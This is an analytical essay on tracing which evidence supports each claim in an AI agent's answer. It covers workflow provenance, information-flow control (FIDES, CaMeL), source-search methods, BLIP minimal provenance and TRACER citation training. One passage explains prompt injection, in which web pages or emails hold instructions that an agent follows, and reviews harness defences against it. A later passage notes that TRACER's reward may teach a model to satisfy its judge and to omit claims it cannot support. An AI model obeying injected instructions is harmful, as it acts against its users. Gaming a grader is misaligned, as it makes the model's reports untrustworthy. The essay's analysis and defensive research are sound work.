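PROV has no terms for prompts or tool calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them as subtypes of PROV's existing types. An AI agent is a PROV agent, and each tool execution or model call is an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a particular model, and generates a response. The PROV relation wasInformedBy links a tool execution to the model calls whose output it used. The same graph holds the ordinary workflow steps and their data, so a user can trace a simulation result back to a prompt.

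Souza and colleagues built this into Flowcept, an open-source program that records workflows as they run. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to access outside tools and data. MCP tools have declared inputs and outputs, so a developer can add one line above a tool's code and Flowcept will log the arguments and returned value of every execution. A wrapper around the model logs the prompt, the response, and the model's name and settings. These records don't depend on the model's own account of what it did, but developers must send model calls through the wrapper for Flowcept to capture them this way.

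Links between steps can lose detail when they are stored. Souza and colleagues describe the model call as informing the tool, while Flowcept's documentation page *Data Schemas* describes the tool as informing the model call and expresses the relation through an agent identifier that all of one agent's steps share. Both directions occur in the supplier run, where a model call wrote the query's text and the query's result then went into the model call that wrote the answer. The shared identifier groups these steps but does not show which informed which, so a reader needs other fields for that, such as the links between dependent tasks.

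For their evaluation, Souza and colleagues used a workflow that imitates one under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for printing metal parts. Sensors at the printer (the "edge") collect data on each layer. A high-performance computer simulates the options for the coming layers and scores them. An agent then prompts GPT-4o, running in the cloud, to choose one. Each decision feeds into the next, so one hallucinated choice could affect every later layer. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was not yet finished.

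The evaluation consists of five example queries, such as finding the prompt behind a surprising decision or the later steps that a decision influenced. Souza and colleagues could answer them from the graph across all three kinds of machine. This is useful because agent frameworks usually keep prompts separate from the rest of the workflow's data. But they call the evaluation preliminary and report no measurements of how often the graph leads to the true cause of an error or how much the recording slows a run.

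I would not be confident in two of the five answers.

The query for the "reasoning" behind a decision returns the text of the model's response, which is the model's own explanation and may not match what produced the decision. The query for the origin of an error follows links backwards from a faulty decision. Because each decision used the one before, the trail from the decision for layer 500 leads through all 499 earlier decisions and their sensor data. This rules out anything outside that trail but does not show where along it the error began.

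*Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* (Aryan and Ekaputra, 2026) describes a system with a related weakness. It also records coding agents' runs in PROV terms, and it adds the reason whenever a policy blocks an action, so a developer can ask why something did not happen. But it uses wasInformedBy to link each action to the one immediately before it, so a chain of these links shows only the order of the actions. The sample trace links a blocked shell command to the test run before it, although nothing in the trace shows that the command used the test results. Aryan and Ekaputra have measured how fast their queries run and plan to test how accurately the answers reconstruct a run.

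### The logging duty in EU law

Under Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems will also have to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as hiring (Annex III), and safety components of regulated products (Annex I). According to the fuller text in Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, the logs are for identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring the system after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation.

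The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, amended the act. The new starting date is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to the annotated text of *Article 12* on a website devoted to the act.

These provisions cover events, not the source of each claim. In the supplier run, a log of the query, the fetch and the writing step would record what happened but would not link C1 to any row. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI work together, logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not meet even Article 12's own aims, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. It proposes recording those interactions, but this would still not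 produce a record of claims.

### The execution graph and the evidence view

PROV records how things came about but does not compare their content, so it cannot express that a table supports or contradicts a claim. The survey by Wang and colleagues adds both relations. It also has "depend-on", a stronger relation than "used", for dependence as defined in the first section.

Wang and colleagues call the full graph of a run, with all nine of their relations, its *execution provenance*. They compute a smaller graph from it for judging evidence, using what they call a projection. The smaller graph keeps the links for support, contradiction, invalidation and derivation of content, and drops those that show what a step received, produced, depended on or set off.

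Before dropping any links, the procedure looks for routes through the steps of the run by which content could have reached a claim. If it finds a route and nobody has recorded whether the content supports the claim, it adds a "support candidate", which means only that the content could have reached the claim. In the survey's worked example, the procedure keeps 7 of a graph's 20 links, drops 13 and adds 4 candidates. One candidate links a memory item to the final answer. Later evidence had contradicted that item, so an auditor can see from the candidate that discredited information may have reached the answer.

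Neither graph can replace the other. Two runs may call different tools but make the same claims on the same evidence. Their evidence views can then be identical, so nobody can reconstruct a run from its evidence view alone. The links that the projection drops do not determine whether a claim is supported, as the news page and C4 showed.

The survey covers 71 works, which Wang and colleagues collected by following citations from 15 starting points, and it identifies three gaps. Each gap rests on only part of that collection:

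- Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses for it. In a table of 27 entries, tools that check claims mostly look at retrieved text and final answers, while tools that enforce safety look at tool calls and their arguments but often don't link claims to evidence. The table lists only each system's main purpose, so it shows that such combinations are uncommon, not that none exists.
- None of 25 benchmark entries tests the whole chain from evidence through tools and memory to the answer. Those with evidence labels for retrieved text contain no tool calls, and those built around attacks on tools have no evidence labels for individual claims.
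- The descriptions of the recording systems do not establish protection against later changes to the log.

To close the second gap, someone first has to decide what the correct graph is, so more benchmarks like the current ones would not be enough. Annotators can reasonably disagree about whether a passage that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency. One solution in the survey is to accept only the smallest graph that explains the output. For C1, that would keep either Acme's pair of rows or Borel's and discard the other, even though each pair supports the claim on its own.

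### One step, four claims

In the supplier graph above, the whole answer derives from both the tables and the news page, so tracing either C1 or C4 returns all of these sources.

Smaller entities don't fix this. PROV sets no minimum size, so a harness could give each row and each claim its own identifier. But a single writing step received all the data and produced all four claims, so the log supplies the same links for each of them:

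```
used(writing, tables)
used(writing, page)
wasGeneratedBy(C1, writing)
wasGeneratedBy(C4, writing)
```

If C1 and C4 traded places, the graph would not change.

For this log, the survey's projection adds eight support candidates, one from each of the two observations to each of the four claims. A reviewer can then record that the tables support C1, C2 and C3. The reviewer may also decide that the page supports neither C1 nor C4, but none of the nine relations means "checked and found not to support", so both candidates stay. The page's links to C1 and C4 then look the same, even though the page prompted C4 and had nothing to do with C1.

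Depend-on cannot separate the claims either, because the survey defines it as starting from a step, not a claim. The writing step presumably depended on the page, but that link covers all four claims. To separate C4, someone would have to add a derivation link from the page to that claim alone, based on a comparison of their content or on the model's own statement. Otherwise, the harness would have to make the model write each claim in a separate step, with only the data meant for that claim.

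More detailed logs would not help, even if they recorded every token. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging at the level of steps. They recommend using the remaining effort to make it possible to rerun a step with something removed, and to set a fixed procedure for judging whether a claim is supported.

### Opening the step

Long before language models, scientific workflows had the problem that a log treating each module as a closed box makes every output depend on every input. Amsterdamer, Davidson and colleagues (2011) combined workflow records with the row-level lineage of databases in *Putting Lipstick on Pig*. They described the inside of each module in Pig Latin, a language for processing large datasets with operations such as filters, joins and grouping. Their system, Lipstick, could then trace an output to particular input rows and to the module's stored state, which may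 change between executions. A user could "zoom out" to see modules as single boxes, or "zoom in" to see the operations within them.

If the writing step had been a Pig Latin program that joined the two tables and kept the late deliveries from Lyon, Lipstick could have traced C1 to s1 with d1 and s2 with d3, and left out the news page. This is possible because each operation's definition determines which input rows produce an output row. Pig Latin programs can also call functions written in other languages, which have no such definition, so the lineage through those functions is coarse again.

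A language model is like those outside functions, so any finer lineage through it has to come from experiments on its input.

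## Tracing dependence through the language model

A harness can narrow down what a model's output might have depended on without knowing how the model works. Apart from what the model learned in training, only the context could have influenced the output. Security researchers use this fact to defend agents against *prompt injection*, an attack in which a web page or email contains instructions that the agent then follows. In their method, called information-flow control, the harness labels every piece of data with its origin and passes the labels on to whatever the agent makes from the data. The harness blocks a risky action if its labels include an untrusted source, but the same labels can also serve as lineage.

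### Labelling everything the model saw

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness of this kind, FIDES. Every kind of label in FIDES needs a rule, called a join (unrelated to joining tables), for combining two labels into one. If the labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", anything made from both is untrusted. If a label lists everyone who could have written a piece of data, the join is the union of the two lists. When FIDES sends a conversation to the model, it labels the output with the join of all the messages' labels, because Costa and colleagues know of no precise way to carry labels through a model.

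Row tags can also serve as labels, with union as the join. All four supplier claims are part of one output, so each gets a label listing the seven rows and the news page n, as in the cautious choice at the end of the section on databases. This label is safe in that it includes every row and page that fed into the claim, provided the harness labelled the inputs correctly. But half of the entries have nothing to do with C1, and the label doesn't show that C4 came from the page and C1 did not.

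The labels also grow as a run continues, because each output becomes part of the next input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, calls this "label explosion", in which every piece of data eventually has the label "everything". The paper treats the passage of labels through language models as an open problem. It suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with degrees of influence, removing inputs and measuring the effect, or tracing the computation inside the model.

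Even the cautious rule misses some influences. Costa and colleagues prove only that FIDES can control *explicit* flows, in which the data itself moves from one place to another. Data can also affect which actions an agent takes. Suppose the agent reads the news page, concludes that d1 is correct, and leaves the delivery table unchanged. The table gets no label from the page, although the page is the reason it didn't change.

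An easy way to narrow down which inputs affected an output is to look for traces of each input in it. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs that insert values into a prompt and pass the model's output on to other code. Its method, PRISM, compares each inserted value with the output and assigns one or more of 25 labels, which range from a verbatim copy through paraphrases, summaries and single scores to no trace. In a test on tracking untrusted data, PRISM scored 81.7% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed flows and false alarms, compared with 47.5% for assuming that every input reaches the output.

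PRISM tests whether an input's content appears in the output, which is different from testing whether the output depends on that input. A note in the context saying that Borel's delay was a typing error would lead the model to leave Borel out of the answer, but the answer might contain no trace of the note.

### Regenerating the answer from less

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, found a way to shorten the label without having to trust an estimate of influence. Their procedure has three steps:

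1. Run the model on the full context C to get an answer y.
2. Look for a smaller set of sources S from which the model would be almost as likely to write y.
3. Run the model again on S alone, return the new answer y′ with the label of S, and discard y.

The second step uses *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. If p₁, …, pₘ are the probabilities that the model gives to the m tokens of y, each in light of the tokens before it, then

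perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(−1/m)

A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and 2 means that it was typically as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss. S qualifies if

perplexity of y given S − perplexity of y given C ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance that the developer chooses. Siddiqui and colleagues used 0.2 in their tests with agents.

The guarantee comes from the third step. If the second step wrongly drops a source that mattered, the label is still correct, because the model wrote y′ without seeing that source. An attacker's instructions in a dropped document can't reach y′ either. The only damage is that y′ may be a worse answer than y. The guarantee has a gap similar to the one in FIDES. The dropped sources helped produce y, and the search used y to choose S, so the dropped sources can still affect which sources the model sees when it writes y′.

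The search can also find alternative sets of documents that each support the answer. In one test question, the user asks for the social security numbers and birth dates of two people. Document A has both facts about the first person. Documents B and C each have one fact about the second person, and D has both. The correct result is {ABC, AD}, which is the why-provenance of the answer. A database would compute this from the query, but here the search has to find it by testing the model.

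The search tests the full set first, then drops sources as long as the answer stays likely. Siddiqui and colleagues prove that it finds all the smallest sets if adding a document never makes the answer less likely. Language models don't always meet this condition, so in practice the search is a heuristic. The number of sets can also be large, since lineage requires a separate label for each source and 14 documents have 16,384 subsets.

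On 64 questions of this kind, the search found exactly the right sets 86% of the time. Asking the model which documents were influential worked in 2% of cases for the smaller of two Llama 2 models and 13% for the larger. The search did less well on pairs of news articles, one trusted and one not. When the trusted article alone was enough, the search detected this in 57% of cases with the smaller model and 39% with the larger.

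The advantage of searching over asking the model may be smaller with current models, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the larger model was much better at naming its sources. In 20 agent conversations in which one source was unnecessary, the larger model named the right sources in 80% of cases and the smaller model in 45%. Searching found the right sources in 95% and 85% of cases, respectively.

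For the supplier answer, the harness would have to run the procedure on each claim separately, because a context that is enough for the whole answer needs the page for C4 and nearly all the rows for the other claims, making it hardly any smaller than the original context. For C1 alone, S could be {s1, d1}. The resulting record applies to the regenerated sentence, so the harness must show the manager that sentence instead of the original. The guarantee doesn't cover the original sentence, because the model wrote it with all eight sources in its context.

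### Moving the work into code

A harness can also stop labels from mixing by keeping data away from the model that plans the work (the planner). If a tool result would change the label of the conversation, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool. If the task requires reading the text, the planner can call a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools and sees only the variables that the planner selects. Its output gets the labels of those variables and of the planner's context.

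This makes it possible to write each claim in its own step. For C1, the planner could send the quarantined model the two tables without the page, so the page could not have affected the wording of C1. The seven rows would still share one label.

Separating the rows requires a program to do the calculation. In CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), the model turns the user's request into a program. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the program uses a restricted form of Python, and the system checks each tool call against the origin of the data in it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues add in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return.

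Here is a program for C2:

```
total = 0
for s in suppliers:
    for d in deliveries:
        if s.city == "Lyon" and d.supplier == s.supplier:
            total = total + d.days_late
```

A rule for passing labels through such a program appears in *SPA* (2026), a recent design for agents that keep data from one request to the next. The result of a step gets the labels of all the variables that the step uses, plus the label of the *control context*, meaning the data that determined whether the step would run. The program above compares 12 pairs of rows, and its condition is true for three of them:

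| Pair | total | Label of total |
|---|---|---|
| s1, d1 | 6 | {s1, d1} |
| s1, d2 | 6 | {s1, d1, d2} |
| s2, d3 | 9 | {s1, s2, d1, d2, d3} |

The final label contains exactly the five rows that a good record for C2 should list. It includes d2, even though that delivery added nothing to the total. It includes the supplier rows only because of the control context, since the addition uses just the number of days. Each row needs its own label for this to work. FIDES allows labels at any depth, but Costa and colleagues labelled only one level in their tests, so a table nested inside another result would have had a single label.

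C3 is harder:

```
late_in_turin = False
for s in suppliers:
    for d in deliveries:
        if s.city == "Turin" and d.supplier == s.supplier and d.days_late > 0:
            late_in_turin = True
```

The condition is never true, so the last line never runs. A harness that labels only the steps that ran would leave `late_in_turin` with an empty label, although its value depended on checking every pair. Siddiqui and colleagues contrast this kind of tracking with *static* analysis, which considers every way a program could run. Because the last line could have run, a static analysis would give the result the labels of all seven rows. This suits C3, which claims an absence and so depends on the whole search. For C2, a static analysis would add s3 and d4, which contributed nothing to the total.

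Static analysis is difficult in Python, even in CaMeL's restricted version. *Operationalizing CaMeL* attributes this to variables that can change type, errors that change which code runs next, and code that can inspect itself. It recommends a simpler language with bounded loops and plain conditions.

Running code gives fine lineage only if the harness follows the variables inside it. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line shell for agents, treats each command as a unit. It joins the labels of all the command's inputs and attaches the joined label to everything the command prints and every file it creates or changes. If the agent saved the two programs above as one script and ran it in Flowsh, the answers for C2 and C3 would have the same label.

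The model still does the planning and handles free text. In CaMeL, the tables cannot have influenced the plan, so the plan's lineage within the run is just the manager's question and the developer's instructions. But the agent can't change its plan in response to what it finds. To explain the delays, for instance, an agent would normally see which deliveries were late and then decide what to look up. Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, by whether the right actions depend on the data. The actions depend on the data in 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in over 40% of the banking and messaging tasks.

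FIDES lets the planner open a variable, but this adds the variable's labels to the planner's context and so to everything that follows. The planner can instead ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the page mentions a transport problem in March, and read only the answer. The label then also records the answer's type, so a reader can tell that at most one bit of information from the page reached the planner.

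Hiding data from the model makes its work harder. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no security rules in force, FIDES completed 64% of the office tasks, compared with 75% for an ordinary agent, and 65% of the banking tasks, compared with 99%. Costa and colleagues found that o1, a later model trained to reason at length, handled variables better, so the loss is probably smaller today. Telling the agent how the labels work also helps. Kolluri and colleagues did this and had the agent justify opening a variable first. Their agent completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without needing a person's approval.

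Labels mix again when a model writes free text. If the program inserts `total` into a fixed sentence, "The Lyon delays total 9 days", the number's label also applies to the sentence. If a model writes the sentence from all the results, every claim again gets every label. C4 needs a model either way, since no simple program can decide whether a strike caused a delay. The program would have to send the page and the late deliveries to the quarantined model, and the answer would get the labels of all these inputs, however the model used them.

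### Searching for text that gives the same answer

Lin and colleagues leave the agent as it is and work backwards from its answer. Their system, BLIP, needs only a question Q, a text T, the answer A that a model gave, and the ability to ask the model again. It treats the text as a series of sentences or table rows and relies on these definitions:

- A **verifiable provenance**, as in the first section, is a part P of the text from which the model again gives A or an equivalent answer.
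- P is **minimal** if removing any one sentence from P changes the answer.
- P is **strictly minimal** if no smaller part of P gives the same answer.

A minimal selection may not be strictly minimal. Suppose a text has four sentences, and the model gives the same answer from the whole text, from the first three sentences, and from the first alone, but from no other selection. The first three sentences are minimal, because removing any one of them changes the answer, but they are not strictly minimal, because the first alone is enough.

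Simpler methods, such as retrieving the passages most similar to the question, often fail to find a verifiable provenance. Lin and colleagues tested retrieval on five sets of 500 questions about research papers, encyclopedia articles, contracts and medical abstracts. Even when they kept the most similar tenth of the text, GPT-4o reproduced its answer in only 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the set. Passages that the models themselves named failed about as often (see the first section).

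BLIP finds a provenance in two phases. The **prune** phase quickly discards most of the text. It cuts the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by how relevant they seem to the question and answer. It then adds blocks from the top of the ranking, asking the model the question each time, until the model gives the original answer again. If about eight blocks are not enough, it switches to a binary search for the number it needs. It keeps the selected blocks in their original order because rearranging them could change their meaning.

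The **refine** phase goes through the remaining sentences from the end, removing each one and restoring it only if the answer changes. A faster version tries to remove one sentence, then two, then four, and returns to one after a failure. Both versions repeat the process until a full pass removes nothing. At that point, removing any single remaining sentence changes the answer, so the result is minimal whatever the task. This takes many calls to the model, although Lin and colleagues keep the total cost close to that of the original question.

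BLIP never accepts a removal that changes the answer, so its results necessarily reproduced the answer in every case. It relies on a language model to decide whether two differently worded answers are equivalent. In a separate test, five models made this judgement correctly 90% to 97% of the time.

The better evidence comes from two sets of 100 questions about tables, for which the correct rows were known. BLIP always selected all of these rows, and in at least 96% of cases it selected nothing else. When three models named the rows themselves, they were exactly right 58% to 83% of the time. The questions required a model to look up and combine rows, the kind of task that suits the method best.

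### When more text changes the answer

The refine phase removes text step by step, so it can get stuck. In the four-sentence example, BLIP returns the first three sentences and never reaches the first sentence alone, because every path to it goes through a pair of sentences that gives a different answer.

Lin and colleagues describe two conditions on tasks. A task is *strongly monotonic* if adding more of the text to a provenance never changes the answer. It is *weakly monotonic* if, for any provenance, there is at least one order in which adding the remaining sentences one at a time never changes the answer. They state a theorem that for weakly monotonic tasks, every minimal provenance is also strictly minimal.

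The theorem is false as stated. Take a text with sentences a, b, c and d, and suppose that only {a}, {a, d}, {a, c, d}, {a, b, c} and the full text give the answer. The task is weakly monotonic, since {a} can grow through {a, d} and {a, c, d} to the full text, and {a, b, c} is one sentence short of the full text. The set {a, b, c} is minimal, because no pair within it gives the answer, but it isn't strictly minimal, because it contains {a}. The proof assumes a chain from {a} to {a, b, c}, but weak monotonicity guarantees only a chain from {a} to the full text.

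The theorem does hold for strongly monotonic tasks. If a smaller set inside P gave the answer, so would every set that contains it. One of those sets is P with a sentence outside the smaller set removed, so P would not be minimal.

Lin and colleagues report that 88% to 94% of tasks are strongly monotonic, depending on the model, and that 97% to 99% are weakly monotonic. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2 Flash, all from 2024 or early 2025, on three of the five question sets.

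For the first figure, Lin and colleagues took one minimal provenance for each question, added other parts of the text at random in 100 different ways, and measured how often the answer stayed the same. They then averaged these shares across questions. A question whose answer stayed the same for 90 of the 100 additions contributes 90% to the average, although the other ten show that the task is not strongly monotonic. The share of strongly monotonic tasks could therefore be much lower than the figure. The test for weak monotonicity also started from a single provenance, whereas the definition covers all of them.

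### The supplier claims under BLIP

BLIP needs a question for each claim. For C1 it could be "Did any Lyon supplier deliver late in March?", with the answer "yes". Suppose the text lists the suppliers, then the deliveries, then the page, pruning removes nothing, and the model reads the tables correctly. The refine phase removes the page and d4. It then removes d3, because Acme's late delivery still makes the answer "yes", and then d2. It keeps d1, because removing it would leave no late delivery. Only s1 is still needed from the suppliers, so the result is {s1, d1}. If the tables had listed Borel first, the result would have been Borel's supplier and delivery rows instead.

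Here is what the same procedure would probably return for all four claims:

| Question | Answer | Minimal provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Did any Lyon supplier deliver late? | yes | {s1, d1} |
| How many days do the Lyon delays total? | 9 | {s1, s2, d1, d3} |
| Did any Turin supplier deliver late? | no | possibly nothing |
| What caused the delays? | the port strike | {n} |

For C1, the result is sufficient but leaves out the alternative. BLIP can look for further provenances by splitting the text in half, testing each half, and continuing with the halves that give the answer. The first five of the eight items contain s1 and d1, so that half gives the answer. But the search would miss Borel's pair, because s2 is in the first half and d3 is in the second, and the search never puts the halves back together. Lin and colleagues do not claim that the search finds every provenance.

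For C3, BLIP's result depends on how the model responds to missing data. If the model answers "no" when it sees no deliveries, BLIP can remove every row and return an empty set. If it replies that it has no data, BLIP will keep some rows, but only those that lead this particular model to answer "no". They do not show that the agent checked every Turin delivery.

Lin and colleagues recognise this limit. They consider a minimal provenance meaningful mainly for questions that correspond to joins, selections, projections and unions, and for totals that can only grow as data is added. It becomes less useful with negation or other aggregates. One example is their average of 1 to 5, for which {3} is a minimal provenance. Another is asking which police officers a document mentions at most three times. A minimal provenance might contain only one mention of each officer, even if the document has two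 or three, so it would not show that anyone had counted the mentions.

### Why the same answer is not enough

Given only {3}, the model averages different data and happens to get the same number. Only the full list shows that the average is 3. This can also happen with a look-up. Lin and colleagues describe a question about the year a paper was published. One of the minimal provenances is an entry in the paper's reference list for a different paper from the same year. The model reads the year from the entry and gives the right answer, but the entry is no evidence for it. They conclude that only a person can tell such a provenance from a good one, since both pass the model's test.

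The test cannot catch a mistake that the model makes consistently, because it reruns the same model that gave the original answer. For C4, the model is given a page about a strike and asked what caused the delays, and it again answers "the strike". The result {n} correctly shows that the claim depends on the page. Yet to someone checking the answer, this unsupported claim appears to have the best record of the four, because a single short source reliably produces it.

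A passage that is enough for the model can also be too little for a reader. Eight people judged BLIP's results on police reports, legal documents, scientific papers and financial documents, and found that 82% contained the right amount of information. One of the failures was a line under the heading "Use of force details" in a police report. It named an officer as both the involved officer and the reporting officer, which left it unclear whether he had used force.

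Reproducing an answer also does not show what the model used the first time. The model may have relied on Borel when it wrote C1, even though Acme's rows also produce the claim. If the model learned the answer in training, it may need no text to reproduce it. The empty set then fairly describes what the answer depended on, but it gives a reader nothing to check.

The most serious problem for lineage arises when one part of the text corrects another. Suppose the delivery table came with a note saying that d1 was a typing error and Acme had been on time. The model therefore disregards d1 and correctly concludes from Borel's delivery that a Lyon supplier was late. BLIP removes text starting from the end. It removes the note first, since the answer is still "yes" without it. It can then remove d3, because without the note, d1 counts as a late delivery again. The resulting set, {s1, d1}, is minimal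 and reproduces the answer every time, but it traces a true claim to the one delivery record that the company had withdrawn.

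## Writing a lineage record for each claim

A harness can have the model write a lineage record with each claim and then check the record, instead of inferring the claim's lineage from experiments. A model's own account of its sources is weak evidence, as the tests of citations showed, but some checks don't rely on the model's honesty. For example, a program can confirm that a row quoted in the record was in an observation.

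### Dividing an answer into claims

Suppose the agent had reported its findings in two sentences: "Acme and Borel, both in Lyon, delivered late in March because of a port strike. The delays total 9 days."

The first sentence makes five claims: Acme is in Lyon, Borel is in Lyon, Acme delivered late, Borel delivered late, and a strike was the cause. The tables support everything except the cause. If the whole sentence had one record, listing s1, s2, d1 and d3, a checker might accept the sentence because those rows support most of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found repeated errors of this kind, in which a model treated a multipart statement as one unit and accepted it on partial evidence.

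In the second sentence, "the delays" could mean the delays of the Lyon suppliers or all delays in March. Both total 9 days, because Cato was on time, so a fact-checker would reach the same verdict either way. But the lineage differs, because the Lyon total comes from s1, s2, d1, d2 and d3, while the total for all suppliers comes from d1, d2, d3 and d4 and needs no supplier rows.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a worse case. A sentence calls a man named Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and a program shortens this to the claim that people have described Miller as an architect. A search then finds a John Miller who designs buildings. The checker correctly marks the shortened claim as supported, but the source is about the wrong person.

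Dividing a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, and each of those claims implies that the state exists. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore require that the claims follow from the text, cover everything in it that someone could verify, and keep the context a checker needs, but they don't score how small the claims are.

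Their method, Claimify, uses a language model in three stages. It removes opinions and other unverifiable content, resolves ambiguous wording, and splits what remains into claims. It puts words added from the context in brackets, as in "The delays [of Lyon suppliers in March] total 9 days". If readers would probably disagree about what a sentence means, Claimify extracts nothing from it, even if parts are clear. This is a sensible precaution in fact-checking, but it lowers claim coverage. A lineage record should keep such a sentence and mark it as ambiguous.

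Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extraction methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. They found that 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the text and that the claims covered 88% of its verifiable details. VeriScore's claims followed from the text equally often but covered only 56% of the details. DnD covered 92%, but 11% of its claims did not follow from the text. All four methods often lost context. For about 19% of Claimify's claims, and slightly more of the others', restoring the context either changed the verdict or showed that the evidence did not support the full claim. Every method ran on GPT-4o, which also did most of the scoring, so newer models may do better.

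### A tool call, a span and a relation

*TRACER* trains a model to write a record alongside each sentence of its answer. The model answers questions about images using seven tools, including a text reader, a web search and a calculator. Each tool call has an identifier, such as OCR_1 or Calculator_2. A record names the tool call, quotes a span of evidence from its observation, and states how the sentence uses that evidence.

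The three possible relations come from *TROVE* (2025), an earlier benchmark for tracing text to its source sentences:

| Relation | How the sentence uses the evidence | Supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | repeats what the observation states | "Acme is in Lyon", from s1 |
| Compression | shortens the observation without new reasoning | "A strike closed a port in early March", from the news page |
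| Inference | combines, compares or calculates | "The Lyon delays total 9 days", from several rows |

All four of the agent's original claims are inferences. Papers draw the boundaries between relations differently. A close paraphrase counts as compression in *TROVE* but as quotation in *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a text-only forerunner of TRACER. *TROVE* also has a fourth class for everything else, including contradiction and negation. *GenProve* dropped it as rare and poorly defined, and TRACER uses only the remaining three. A TRACER record therefore has no label for an observation that contradicts the sentence.

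In this format, the record for C2 might be:

```
The Lyon delays in March total 9 days.
   Database_1   "d1 | Acme | 6 days late"    Inference
   Database_1   "d3 | Borel | 3 days late"   Inference
```

*TRACER* applies four checks:

1. **Schema:** the output parses, and every sentence has a number and at least one record.
2. **Tool call:** the call named in the record took place.
3. **Source:** the quoted span comes from that call's observation.
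4. **Relation:** the span supports the sentence in the way the label indicates.

The record above would pass the first three, and a judge could well accept the relation, since 6 + 3 = 9. But the record omits d2 and the rows that place Acme and Borel in Lyon.

During reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training favours those that score well, the reward for an answer is

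reward = A · T · (1 + 0.5 · E)

A is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if every record passes every check and 0 otherwise. E is the share of the agent's tool calls that at least one valid record cites. Because the terms are multiplied, one failed record reduces the reward to zero.

The supplier run made two tool calls, the query and the fetch. Suppose the answer counts as correct. If all the records pass and cite both calls, the reward is 1.5. If the model omits C4 and cites only the query, E is 1/2 and the reward is 1.25. If it includes C4 and the judge rejects that record, the reward is 0. The reward therefore favors omitting a claim that the model can't support. It also slightly favors finding some use for the news page, because a valid citation to the page adds 0.25.

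The reward doesn't encourage complete records, because one record per sentence is enough and each further record is another chance to fail. The training data averages 1.07 records per sentence, but C1 needs four rows to show both late suppliers. Even with all four rows, a flat list can't show which ones are alternatives, whereas a provenance polynomial can. The format also can't mark a sentence as having no source, because the schema requires a record.

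### TRACE-BENCH

TRACER's training and test data, TRACE-BENCH, come from ToolVQA, an existing collection of image questions with recorded tool calls. A vision-language model received each recorded run and the correct answer, then wrote a new response and a record for each sentence in it. The records therefore describe a good explanation of the answer, which may differ from what the original agent relied on.

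An automated filter then kept 14,183 of 23,655 candidates. It first removed responses with wrong answers or malformed records. Next, it hid each piece of cited evidence and discarded the example if neither the answer nor its records changed. Finally, a language model checked the sources and relations of the remaining responses.

Like the test for counterfactual causes, this test works poorly for claims with alternative support, such as C1. *TRACER* treats an unchanged answer as a sign that the citation may be redundant. A record citing Acme's rows would pass the filter only if the filter counted a switch to Borel's rows as a change, so TRACE-BENCH may contain few claims with alternative support.

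The main results are for one model with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, on 2,550 test questions:

| Training | Correct answers | Traceability accuracy | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use only, without records | 70.94% | – | 4,949 |
| TRACER, supervised | 73.56% | 77.53% | 4,034 |
| TRACER, with reinforcement learning | 78.23% | 93.61% | 3,486 |

An answer counts as traceable only if all its records pass. Training on records also made the answers slightly more accurate and reduced the number of tool calls. The comparison included three commercial models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools, answered 54.43% of the questions correctly. All three are now much weaker than the best current models, and none had TRACER's training on this kind of question, so we can learn little about current systems from the comparison. Their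 traceability was not compared because they wrote no records.

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged traceability. Its instructions covered the tool call, the quoted text and the relation, although a program could check the first two by searching the log. The reward used the same checks as the test, so the model may partly have learned what a judge accepts. The F1 score for matching the benchmark's own records also rose, from 70.70% to 90.52%, which is some evidence of a real improvement, although a language model had written and screened those records too.

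The all-or-nothing rule was apparently not the main cause of the improvement. Traceability was still 91.67% without T in the reward, but fell to 87.28% without E. This makes sense because E counts only valid records, so it also rewards accuracy.

Other tests suggest that exact records are much harder to produce. Wei and colleagues asked 14 models to answer questions from several documents and write a record for each sentence of the answer. A record was correct only if it matched the reference's document, sentence and relation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of 43% and GPT-5 had 18%, although nearly all their output was well formed. An 8-billion-parameter model trained for the task reached 51%, and it reached 92% in a separate test where only the document had to match. Compression and inference were much harder than quotation. These scores probably understate how many records were acceptable,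 because a model loses points for choosing a different sentence that supports the claim equally well.

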